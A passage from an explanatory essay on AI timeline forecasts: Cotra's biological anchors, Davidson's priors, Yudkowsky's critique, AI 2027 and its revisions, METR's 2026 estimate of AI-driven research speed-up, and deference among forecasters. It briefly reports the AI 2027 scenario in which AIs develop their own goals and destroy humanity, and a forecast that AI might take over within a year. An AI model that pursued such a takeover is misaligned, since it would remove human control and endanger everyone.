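**Neural networks.** Cotra relied mostly on the three neural network anchors, which start from a model that performs 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain. They differ in the "effective horizon length", roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is about one word for a model learning to predict the next word, but might be years for one learning to run a company well.

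Cotra considered the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection had produced that ability in animals whose generations lasted months or years, so training might need examples of similar length. But she also listed ways developers might avoid this, such as training a model to imitate experts, rewarding steps that people judged promising, or breaking a long task into short ones. Epoch later investigated horizon length in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* and tentatively concluded that the idea could not be used in practice, partly because nobody could measure horizon length accurately.

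According to Epoch AI, Cotra gave the three neural network anchors 65% of the weight, including 30% for the medium horizon. She gave the genome and evolution anchors 10% each and the lifetime anchor 5%, and kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes him as objecting mainly to this "ecumenical" approach.

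### One anchor from start to date

For the neural network anchors, Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the number of operations per second of experience, H is the horizon length in seconds, and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. K × P^α is the number of training examples, a relationship she estimated from existing models. For the medium horizon, the calculation runs as follows:

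1. F is 10¹⁶.
2. P is about 3 × 10¹⁴, since existing networks suggested roughly 30 operations per second for each parameter.
3. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples.
4. H is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds.

The product is about 2 × 10³⁵. Cotra entered a range of values for each input instead of a single number, and her median was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴.

To find the date, Cotra started with the 2020 price of computing, which she put at about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that price, the training run would have cost $300,000 trillion, more than 3,000 times the world's annual output. She expected computing prices to halve about every two and a half years, and the FLOP requirement to halve every two to three years as algorithms improved. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and would double every two years until it reached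 1% of the richest country's GDP.

| | 2020 | 2044 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed, halving every 2.5 years | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3.9 × 10³¹ | 2.9 × 10³¹ |
| FLOP per dollar, doubling every 2.5 years | 10¹⁷ | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Cost of the training run | $300,000 trillion | $500 billion | $290 billion |
| Largest affordable budget | – | $430 billion | $440 billion |

The run becomes affordable during 2044. This calculation assumes that American GDP grows by 3% a year and leaves out the limits Cotra placed on total algorithmic progress. The same steps give about 2035 for the short horizon and 2058 for the long one. The long horizon needs ten million times as much computation as the short one, but this delays the date by only about 23 years because several factors improve exponentially at once. For the same reason, the dates depend heavily on the assumed rates of improvement.

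### The 2020 distribution

With all the anchors combined, the model gave about an 8% chance that enough computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also ran the model with more cautious and more aggressive assumptions, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares the results.

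| Chance of transformative AI | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The aggressive figure for 2036 is more than twenty times the conservative one, although both come from Cotra's model. Cotra also thought the model was probably too aggressive about the next few years, because unexpected obstacles could cause delays, and too conservative about dates more than fifty years away, because researchers might by then have found a cheaper way to build transformative AI.

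### What GPT-3 changed

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, when the report was nearly finished, and Cotra saw it as evidence against very short timelines. OpenAI had trained the model on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language. It could learn a task from a few examples in its instructions, but mostly tasks that a person would already know how to do and could finish in under a minute.

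A year later Karnofsky drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same model. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* he noted that by the report's measure GPT-3 was slightly smaller than a mouse brain, and that models 100 to 1,000 times larger would approach the size of a human brain. He compared GPT-3's writing to that of a person who thinks for at most a second about each word. The report had suggested that models of about GPT-3's size might soon do what people can do with a second's thought, so he saw GPT-3 as consistent with the report.

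In August 2022, Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) that when she published the report, she had given transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. She raised that to 35%, and put the chance at 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

Cotra's forecast changed partly because she now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative, since it would probably lead to the other capabilities quite quickly. She also thought that models might not need special training in how to learn, which made the short horizon more plausible. She added an anchor that extrapolated directly from GPT-3 to larger models of the same kind. Two more years of scaling had also produced steady progress, some of it surprisingly fast, and no major failures.

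These changes are to specific premises, so other people could check whether they agreed with each one. But because she lowered the bar, the 2040 forecast is for a somewhat easier target than the 2050 one, so the ten-year shift overstates how much her view of technical progress had changed.

### Davidson's estimate from the history of attempts

In 2021 Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson published a report for Open Philanthropy that did not use the brain as a reference point. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard once a year how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asked what chance this person should give to AGI being built by 2036.

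The simplest answer comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n attempts have all failed. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/66, and the chance of at least one success by 2036 is about 20%. But before any attempts (n = 0), the chance is 1/2, so someone applying the rule in 1956 would have expected an even chance of AGI within a year.

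Davidson replaced that 1/2 with a "first-trial probability" of 1/X, which reflects how hard the problem should have looked at the start. After n failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(X + n), and the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (X + n + m − 1)

With X = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or about 4%. It is 9% if X is 100 and about 1.5% if X is 1,000. Davidson chose this range by considering how often a serious scientific field succeeds when it tries to build an ambitious technology. The choice is largely a matter of judgment, and he acknowledged that it affects the answer more than any other input.

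Under the formula, past failures also lower the chance of AGI only slightly. With X at 300, 64 years without AGI reduce the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must therefore have a reason other than the field's record so far, such as a belief that the problem was always likely to take many centuries.

Davidson also counted attempts by researchers' working years and by increases in computing power. Both were growing fast, so many more attempts would fit into the years before 2036, and his central estimates rose to 8% and 15% respectively. Combining the three methods with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

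Cotra's best guess was an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point that other evidence could change, so the two estimates do not contradict each other. But the gap shows how much of Cotra's confidence about this century came from her comparison with the brain and her expectation that computing would keep getting cheaper. Someone who rejected both would have had an estimate close to 20%.

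### Yudkowsky's criticism

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue that begins with an imaginary Hans Moravec forecasting strong AI for about 2010. Moravec defends the date by saying that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move it only about seven years. Yudkowsky replies that the date depends on three things:

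- how much computing power is available, which people can measure and plot on a graph;
- how fast knowledge of algorithms and cognition advances, which is much harder to measure;
- how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

A forecaster who doesn't know the third cannot get a date from the first, however regular the graph. Yudkowsky illustrated this with his joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ required to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could date the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

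He also denied that the brain was a good guide to how much computation was required, since he had long considered it badly designed. Because neurons are slow, the brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel, and a fast chip can do some of the same work in far fewer operations. He put the brain's energy efficiency at about half a million times below the physical limit, and thought its software for general intelligence, which had evolved recently, was probably inefficient too. He argued that with enough knowledge, people could build a mind as capable as a human's that used less computation than the brain.

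*Bio Anchors*, a repost of Scott Alexander's review, explains that Yudkowsky thought Moravec's imagined date had been too early because Moravec left out the compute needed for training. Cotra included it, but Yudkowsky expected her date to be too late because researchers would find new methods that made her calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods would not produce AGI until the 2050s, people would probably discover better ones first.

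### The replies to Yudkowsky

One reply is that Cotra had already allowed for better algorithms. Yudkowsky attributed this argument to an imaginary Open Philanthropy, in a passage that *Moore's Law* reproduces. He objected that a steady halving every two or three years describes gradual improvement but not a new kind of AI. He was right that Cotra could not predict from past trends when someone would invent one. Spreading her probability over many orders of magnitude gave her some protection against this, but she used fixed rates of improvement.

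Karnofsky replied on his blog Cold Takes that the report was better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it. If a crude and expensive method would probably become affordable this century, and researchers might also find something cheaper, then transformative AI is likely to arrive this century. Most of Yudkowsky's criticism does not undermine this argument, since an unknown shortcut can only bring the date forward. The argument still assumes that the crude method would work and that computing keeps getting cheaper. It is also a poor defence of a 2050 median, the number most people remembered.

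The report's defenders could also point out that critics were able to change its assumptions and see how the forecast changed. Marius Hobbhahn did this in 2022 in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and concluded that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as the rate at which prices fell.

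### How the inputs have fared

In 2025 John Crox used data from Epoch to check Davidson's takeoff model, which builds on Cotra's. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) applies the results to both models. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, and largely anticipated the rush to build data centres. They left out changes in the length of training runs. Their large error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3.

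Altogether, they had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold growth. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study of image classifiers, which found that by 2019 the best program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a program from 2012, to reach the same accuracy. The requirement had therefore halved about every sixteen months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because large groups of researchers had worked directly on the image test and nobody could work directly on a model that did not yet exist. But even without this adjustment, the study implied only a 1.7-fold improvement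 each year, so most of the error came from using image classifiers as a guide to the most advanced AI.

Crox reran Davidson's model with the new data and got a date of 2030 for AGI. The date from the medium-horizon calculation above shifts similarly, from 2044 to 2032, if algorithms improve threefold each year and everything else stays the same.

This partly supports both Yudkowsky and Cotra. The input that failed was one that Yudkowsky had said would be hard to measure. But Astral Codex Ten points out that no new kind of AI has replaced deep learning, and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra assumed. With better measurements of algorithmic progress, her framework produced a date that many forecasters now find reasonable. Their agreement does not confirm the date, because AGI has not arrived and some of them use models descended from hers. *AI Futures Timelines and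 Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the line from Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg through Cotra to Davidson's model and a later one from Epoch.

The anchors themselves are harder to check. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year would bring the effective total to roughly 5 × 10²⁹ in 2026. That is well past the lifetime anchor's median, and transformative AI has not arrived, so Cotra was probably right to give that anchor a weight of only 5%. The short-horizon anchor's median is about twenty times higher than the 2026 total. Much of the training of today's models is next-word prediction, which has a very short horizon, yet they can complete tasks that take people many hours. This suggests that short-horizon training carries over to longer tasks better than Cotra expected in 2020, although developers now also train models on long tasks directly.

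The 2030 date also depends on growth continuing at its recent pace. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. That is still very fast, but slower than the 3.6-fold annual growth in training computation behind the 10.7-fold figure, though the two measures are not directly comparable. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's research computing and the length of task its models could complete both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025. In its model, the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of research computing. If that is right, a slowdown in spending would also slow improvement in AI capabilities, and Cotra's dates for the later anchors could become relevant again.

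## AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Unlike Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which was a technical report with adjustable inputs, it is a story that describes month by month how AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. Many readers took the title as the authors' prediction, although the authors' median dates were later. The authors moved those dates even later during 2025 and much earlier during 2026, and they published their reasons, so readers can follow the forecast's changes almost step by step.

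### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes the years 2022 to 2026 as if they had already happened. Kokotajlo wrote the history of 2022 first, then wrote 2023 assuming that history was true, and so on. He thought most authors start from an ending and work backwards, which is not how real events unfold. The full title, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, is slightly misleading because he described the story as the most plausible detailed course of events he could think of, which is closer to a mode than a median.

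Daniel Kokotajlo reviewed how his earlier predictions had turned out with the interviewer Clara Collier in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). More than a year before ChatGPT, he had predicted that AI companies would earn back their training costs by 2023, and that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering. He had extrapolated the growth in model size, drawing on Cotra's work among others, and then asked what the obvious next step would be. He wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, and he overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories.

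*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 completely right, nine unclear or partly right, and seven wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were completely right, compared with seven of the 16 for 2024. These figures are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Still, few people in 2021 had published forecasts that were as detailed and turned out to be as accurate.

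This record gave Kokotajlo credibility. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired him a year later, and after leaving in 2024 he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. Scott Alexander, a co-author, began his announcement of *AI 2027* with the success of the 2021 scenario. Collier found parts of the new scenario implausible but was uneasy about dismissing them after rereading the old one. When Collier asked how much the record should count, Kokotajlo replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." That seems right. *AI 2027* depends on AI greatly speeding up its own development, and the 2021 scenario ends before that happens, so its success doesn't test that step.

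### The scenario and the models behind it

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company a few months ahead of its rivals. Its AI agents are unreliable in 2025 but automate coding early in 2027 and then the rest of AI research. Superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote an ending in which the race with China continues and AI destroys humanity, then added a more hopeful one in which the developers slow down. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

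In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland, another co-author, said they chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. He recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Even a story with ten independent steps that are each 80% likely has only an 11% chance of coming entirely true. The scenario could therefore be their best single guess and still be very unlikely to happen as written.

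The plot of "AI 2027" relies on I. J. Good's old argument that machines able to design better machines will improve faster and faster. The scenario adds a sequence of events, starting with automated coding, and estimates how much each generation of AI would speed up research. Separate models forecast the arrival date of the first step, a "superhuman coder" that does the coding in AI research much faster and more cheaply than people.

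Those models drew heavily on METR's time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling about every 4.7 months. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 as part of an effort to keep up with AI models. *METR Time Horizons* cautions that these are all coding tasks, which AI companies work especially hard on, so progress elsewhere may be slower.

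The first model projected when AI's 80% time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete 80% of the time, would be long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave about 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. The second model estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and added time for skills the benchmark doesn't test. Both models then accounted for AI's help with research.

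### Criticisms of the models

In mid-2025 a computational physicist examined the code and published a long critique, objecting above all to the accelerating curve. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months from any starting point, so even an AI that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would become a superhuman coder by early 2029. The critic also projected the allowance for AI's help back to 2022 and found that it implied a far larger speed-up since then than the 3% to 30% one of the forecasters had estimated.

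The critic also found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, not the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. A graph that the forecasters had shared widely did not come from the model. METR had only eleven data points, and the critic drew six curves that arguably fitted them, with dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that the graph was wrong and paid the critic a $500 reward. They defended using judgement for important factors that nobody had measured. They also thought an accelerating curve was plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires less new skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They said the model was flawed but still the least bad one available.

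The critic was right that the models provided little evidence beyond METR's trend and the forecasters' own judgement. A simulation with so many inputs set by hand will mostly return what its authors already expect. But the models did change the authors' minds. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the models.

### How the message changed

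Alexander explained at the launch that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The team had always been open about the difference, but the website mentioned the later medians in a footnote, which far fewer people would see than the title. They did not add a paragraph about the later medians to the front page until November 2025.

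The AI Futures Project published its clarification in January 2026. Some journalists had compared the old mode with the new medians and implied that the authors were confident about 2027. Others had mistaken the dates on the project's website for Kokotajlo's own view, when the site had at first shown results from Lifland's assumptions. The journalists were right that the authors now expected AGI later. Since April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

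The errors persisted after the correction. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. The article got both years wrong, and by October he had been moving his forecasts earlier for months.

### The scenario against events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared how fast each measured quantity had moved with the pace predicted in the scenario. They estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

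| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

At 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, the 21 months from its publication to the start of 2027 become about 32, which moves the start of the takeoff to late 2027. The 65% figure is a self-assessment, and averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start. METR's 80% time horizon had kept up with a corrected version of the model's trajectory, but that does little to support the accelerating curve, because over ten months a curve that starts with a 4.5-month doubling time rises about fivefold whether or not the doublings get shorter.

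Todd compared several groups of forecasters in October 2026, and the scenario did well. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though the result has not yet been formally validated. Leaders of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

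Todd called *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. That figure comes from the scenario's own authors, so it is not an independent check. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year.

Even good forecasts of test scores leave open when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI points out that people with long timelines can expect scores to rise as fast as people with short timelines do, because they doubt that the tests are strong evidence about human-level AI.

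### How the dates moved in 2026

After January 2026, the authors mostly forecast when the "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
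| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, an AI that would allow a company to replace all its human researchers.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the large change in April. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The update also gives a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was near.

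Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described the August change as slight. They had added a simpler method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If U is today's uplift, U* the uplift of an automated coder, and d the time in which U − 1 doubles, then the wait is:

d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were U = 2, U* = 20 and d = 5 months, which gives a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. The result depends heavily on U, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. The lowest figure from METR's experiment, 1.04, would delay it until spring 2030. METR (2026) thought its own figures were too low, because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

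Surveys at Anthropic implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months for U − 1. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. This moved the formula's result about six months later, so the result depended partly on his trust in other researchers' judgment.

The three forecasters still disagreed widely about how late an automated coder might come. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, Halstead by 2050 and Lifland by 2070.

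### The METR estimate

On November 5, 2026, METR published the estimate that led all the forecasters to move their dates to 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. No speedup between 1.3 and 3 times would have surprised them.

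The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

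METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is much harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

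Five days later Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If the causes of a speed-up multiply, 80% of a twofold speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. Lifland's team judged that 1.7 was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* forecast, even though most other measures were still behind it.

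They then tried several forecasting methods. Extending the recent pace in a straight line led to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and most of the other methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods relied heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. One method kept only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate, although such a speed-up had been very unlikely under that model. They discussed why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors.

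The authors assumed in their forecasts that nobody would deliberately slow AI down much. They revised their dates in response to evidence, but a change of more than a year within three months shows how unsettled those dates were.

### What this means for the older takeoff arguments

METR's report is the most direct attempt so far to measure the feedback loop that Good described. If its estimate is roughly right, it quantifies an intermediate period in which AI speeds up research substantially while people still direct the work, which Paul Christiano expected and Yudkowsky largely did not.

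A gradual start can still lead to a very short takeoff. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano himself thought AI might take over within six to twelve months.

The straight-line forecast for late 2027 assumes no further acceleration, so someone could accept it and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. Whether one follows depends on how quickly research gets harder. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what the present pace already requires. She now works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

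In Cotra's calculation, AI progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Her simple model treats labour and experiments as equally important, which makes the pace of algorithmic progress proportional to the square root of labour × computing power. With the same computing power, researchers would therefore have to get four to nine times as much done. She raised this to about ten because the easier improvements run out sooner at the faster pace.

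Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about twelve, which is close, but self-reports are weak evidence. In a survey by METR (2026), people typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Cotra concluded that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her model also gives a reason to doubt this, because its square root means that a hundredfold increase in labour makes algorithms improve only ten times as fast unless computing power grows too. This is a mild version of Michael Littman's objection that a clever machine still has to wait for its experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But progress at twice the old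 pace might not reveal a bottleneck that would matter at ten times the old pace.

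## Whom people defer to, and what individuals say changed their minds

Even people who build their own forecasting models defer to one another's judgment. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo chose one of his inputs partly because he trusted the judgment of two other researchers. Most people with an opinion on timelines have no model, so they probably took their date from someone else. In October 2022 Sam Clarke asked users of two online forums whose views they relied on. Several well-known researchers have explained what changed their minds, mostly crediting AI systems they had seen rather than anything they had read.

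### The 2022 deference survey

The Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong are websites where many people in the AI safety community discuss their work. Clarke asked users to rank the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. The question was open to anyone, and 91 people answered.

The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own judgment, each given at least twice as often as any of the rest. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with at least roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below this group. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third hardly changed the results.

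These names represent fewer separate views than their number suggests. Clarke and a colleague grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report together as Open Philanthropy because their views depended on similar assumptions. A respondent who named all three people may therefore have been relying on little more than one source. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute formed a second group, and Kokotajlo a third.

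Metaculus and the surveys by Katja Grace's team got less weight than the organisers had expected. Epoch AI chose different weights when it combined forecasts based on judgment, giving 40% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, 23% to Metaculus, 17% to Cotra and 12% to Karnofsky. The medians of the first three all fell between 2039 and 2043, which limited how much the weights mattered. Karnofsky's median was 2060, and the combined median was 2045. Forecasters at Samotsvety and on Metaculus could read Cotra's report, so their agreement with her may not be independent.

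Fewer people probably relied on their own judgment than said they did. The organisers suspected that some gave this answer because forum users admire independent thinking. One respondent later admitted having been too eager to claim an independent view. That view was a mixture of intuitions, doubts about other people's methods and beliefs picked up from friends, who were influenced by Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

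The survey provides almost no evidence about machine learning researchers. Its respondents were forum users who noticed the announcement and chose to answer, and they may not be representative even of those forums. Severin Field's later survey found that many academic researchers barely knew one of the central terms of AI safety, so they probably listen to different people, if they defer to anyone. Clarke also asked only for a ranking, so someone who copied Cotra's date counts the same as someone who gave it slightly more weight than two others.

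### Counting one opinion many times

Clarke (2022) argued in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that if few people form their own view and most don't say whom they are following, everyone may treat everyone else's forecast as new evidence when all the forecasts come from the same ten or so people. They then become too confident, and a group of friends can converge on a date for no good reason.

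Suppose five people repeat one report's forecast of 2050, and a sixth has worked out 2035 independently. The average of all six is about 2047. But there are only two sources, and their average is about 2042. Taking the median makes the problem worse, because the median of the six answers is 2050 and the independent forecast has no effect on it. (Giving the two sources equal weight is itself a choice. If the five had each checked the report carefully, their agreement would be a reason to trust it more.)

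People are rarely exact copies of one another, so it helps to measure partial overlap. If n people are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent opinions:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, all n opinions count. When ρ is 1, they count as one.

| Number of people | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
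|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between forecasters' errors, so asking more people eventually adds almost nothing. If each forecast is typically wrong by 15 years, someone who treats 100 forecasts as independent will expect their average to be wrong by only a year and a half. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average will typically be wrong by more than eight years. Nobody has measured ρ for AI timelines, and measuring it directly will be impossible until AGI arrives and the errors are known.

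Double counting also distorts probabilities. One commenter on Clarke's essay mentioned a rule for combining opinions, in which a person with no earlier evidence multiplies their own odds by the other person's. Someone who starts at even odds and hears a 60% forecast (odds of 1.5 to 1) should move to 60%. If ten people say 60% and each has separate evidence, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If all ten are repeating one person, the forecast should stay at 60%.

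An information cascade can begin when people give their opinions in turn. Suppose each person has private evidence about whether AGI will come early or late, and this evidence is right two times in three. If the first two people say "early", a third whose own evidence points to "late" should still say "early", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. From then on, everyone should say "early" whatever their own evidence, so their answers give later people no new information. The first two people will both be misled one time in nine, and in that case even a hundred sensible people will agree on the wrong answer.

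Another commenter saw something similar in 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. Some of those people had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later, so trusting Hassabis worked out well, but these people's agreement added little evidence beyond his opinion.

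### When it makes sense to defer

Most people can't check a forecast like Cotra's, which draws on neuroscience, the economics of computer chips and the theory of machine learning. In a 2026 forum post about deference, one user pointed out that nobody seriously proposes forming a completely independent view, which would mean ignoring all existing forecasts, learning machine learning from scratch and building a new model of computing power. The user added that groups of forecasters and prediction markets often do better than clever individuals. But that record comes mostly from short-range questions. Benjamin Todd found that superforecasters had done worse than AI experts at predicting recent AI progress, and that the experts had themselves been too cautious.

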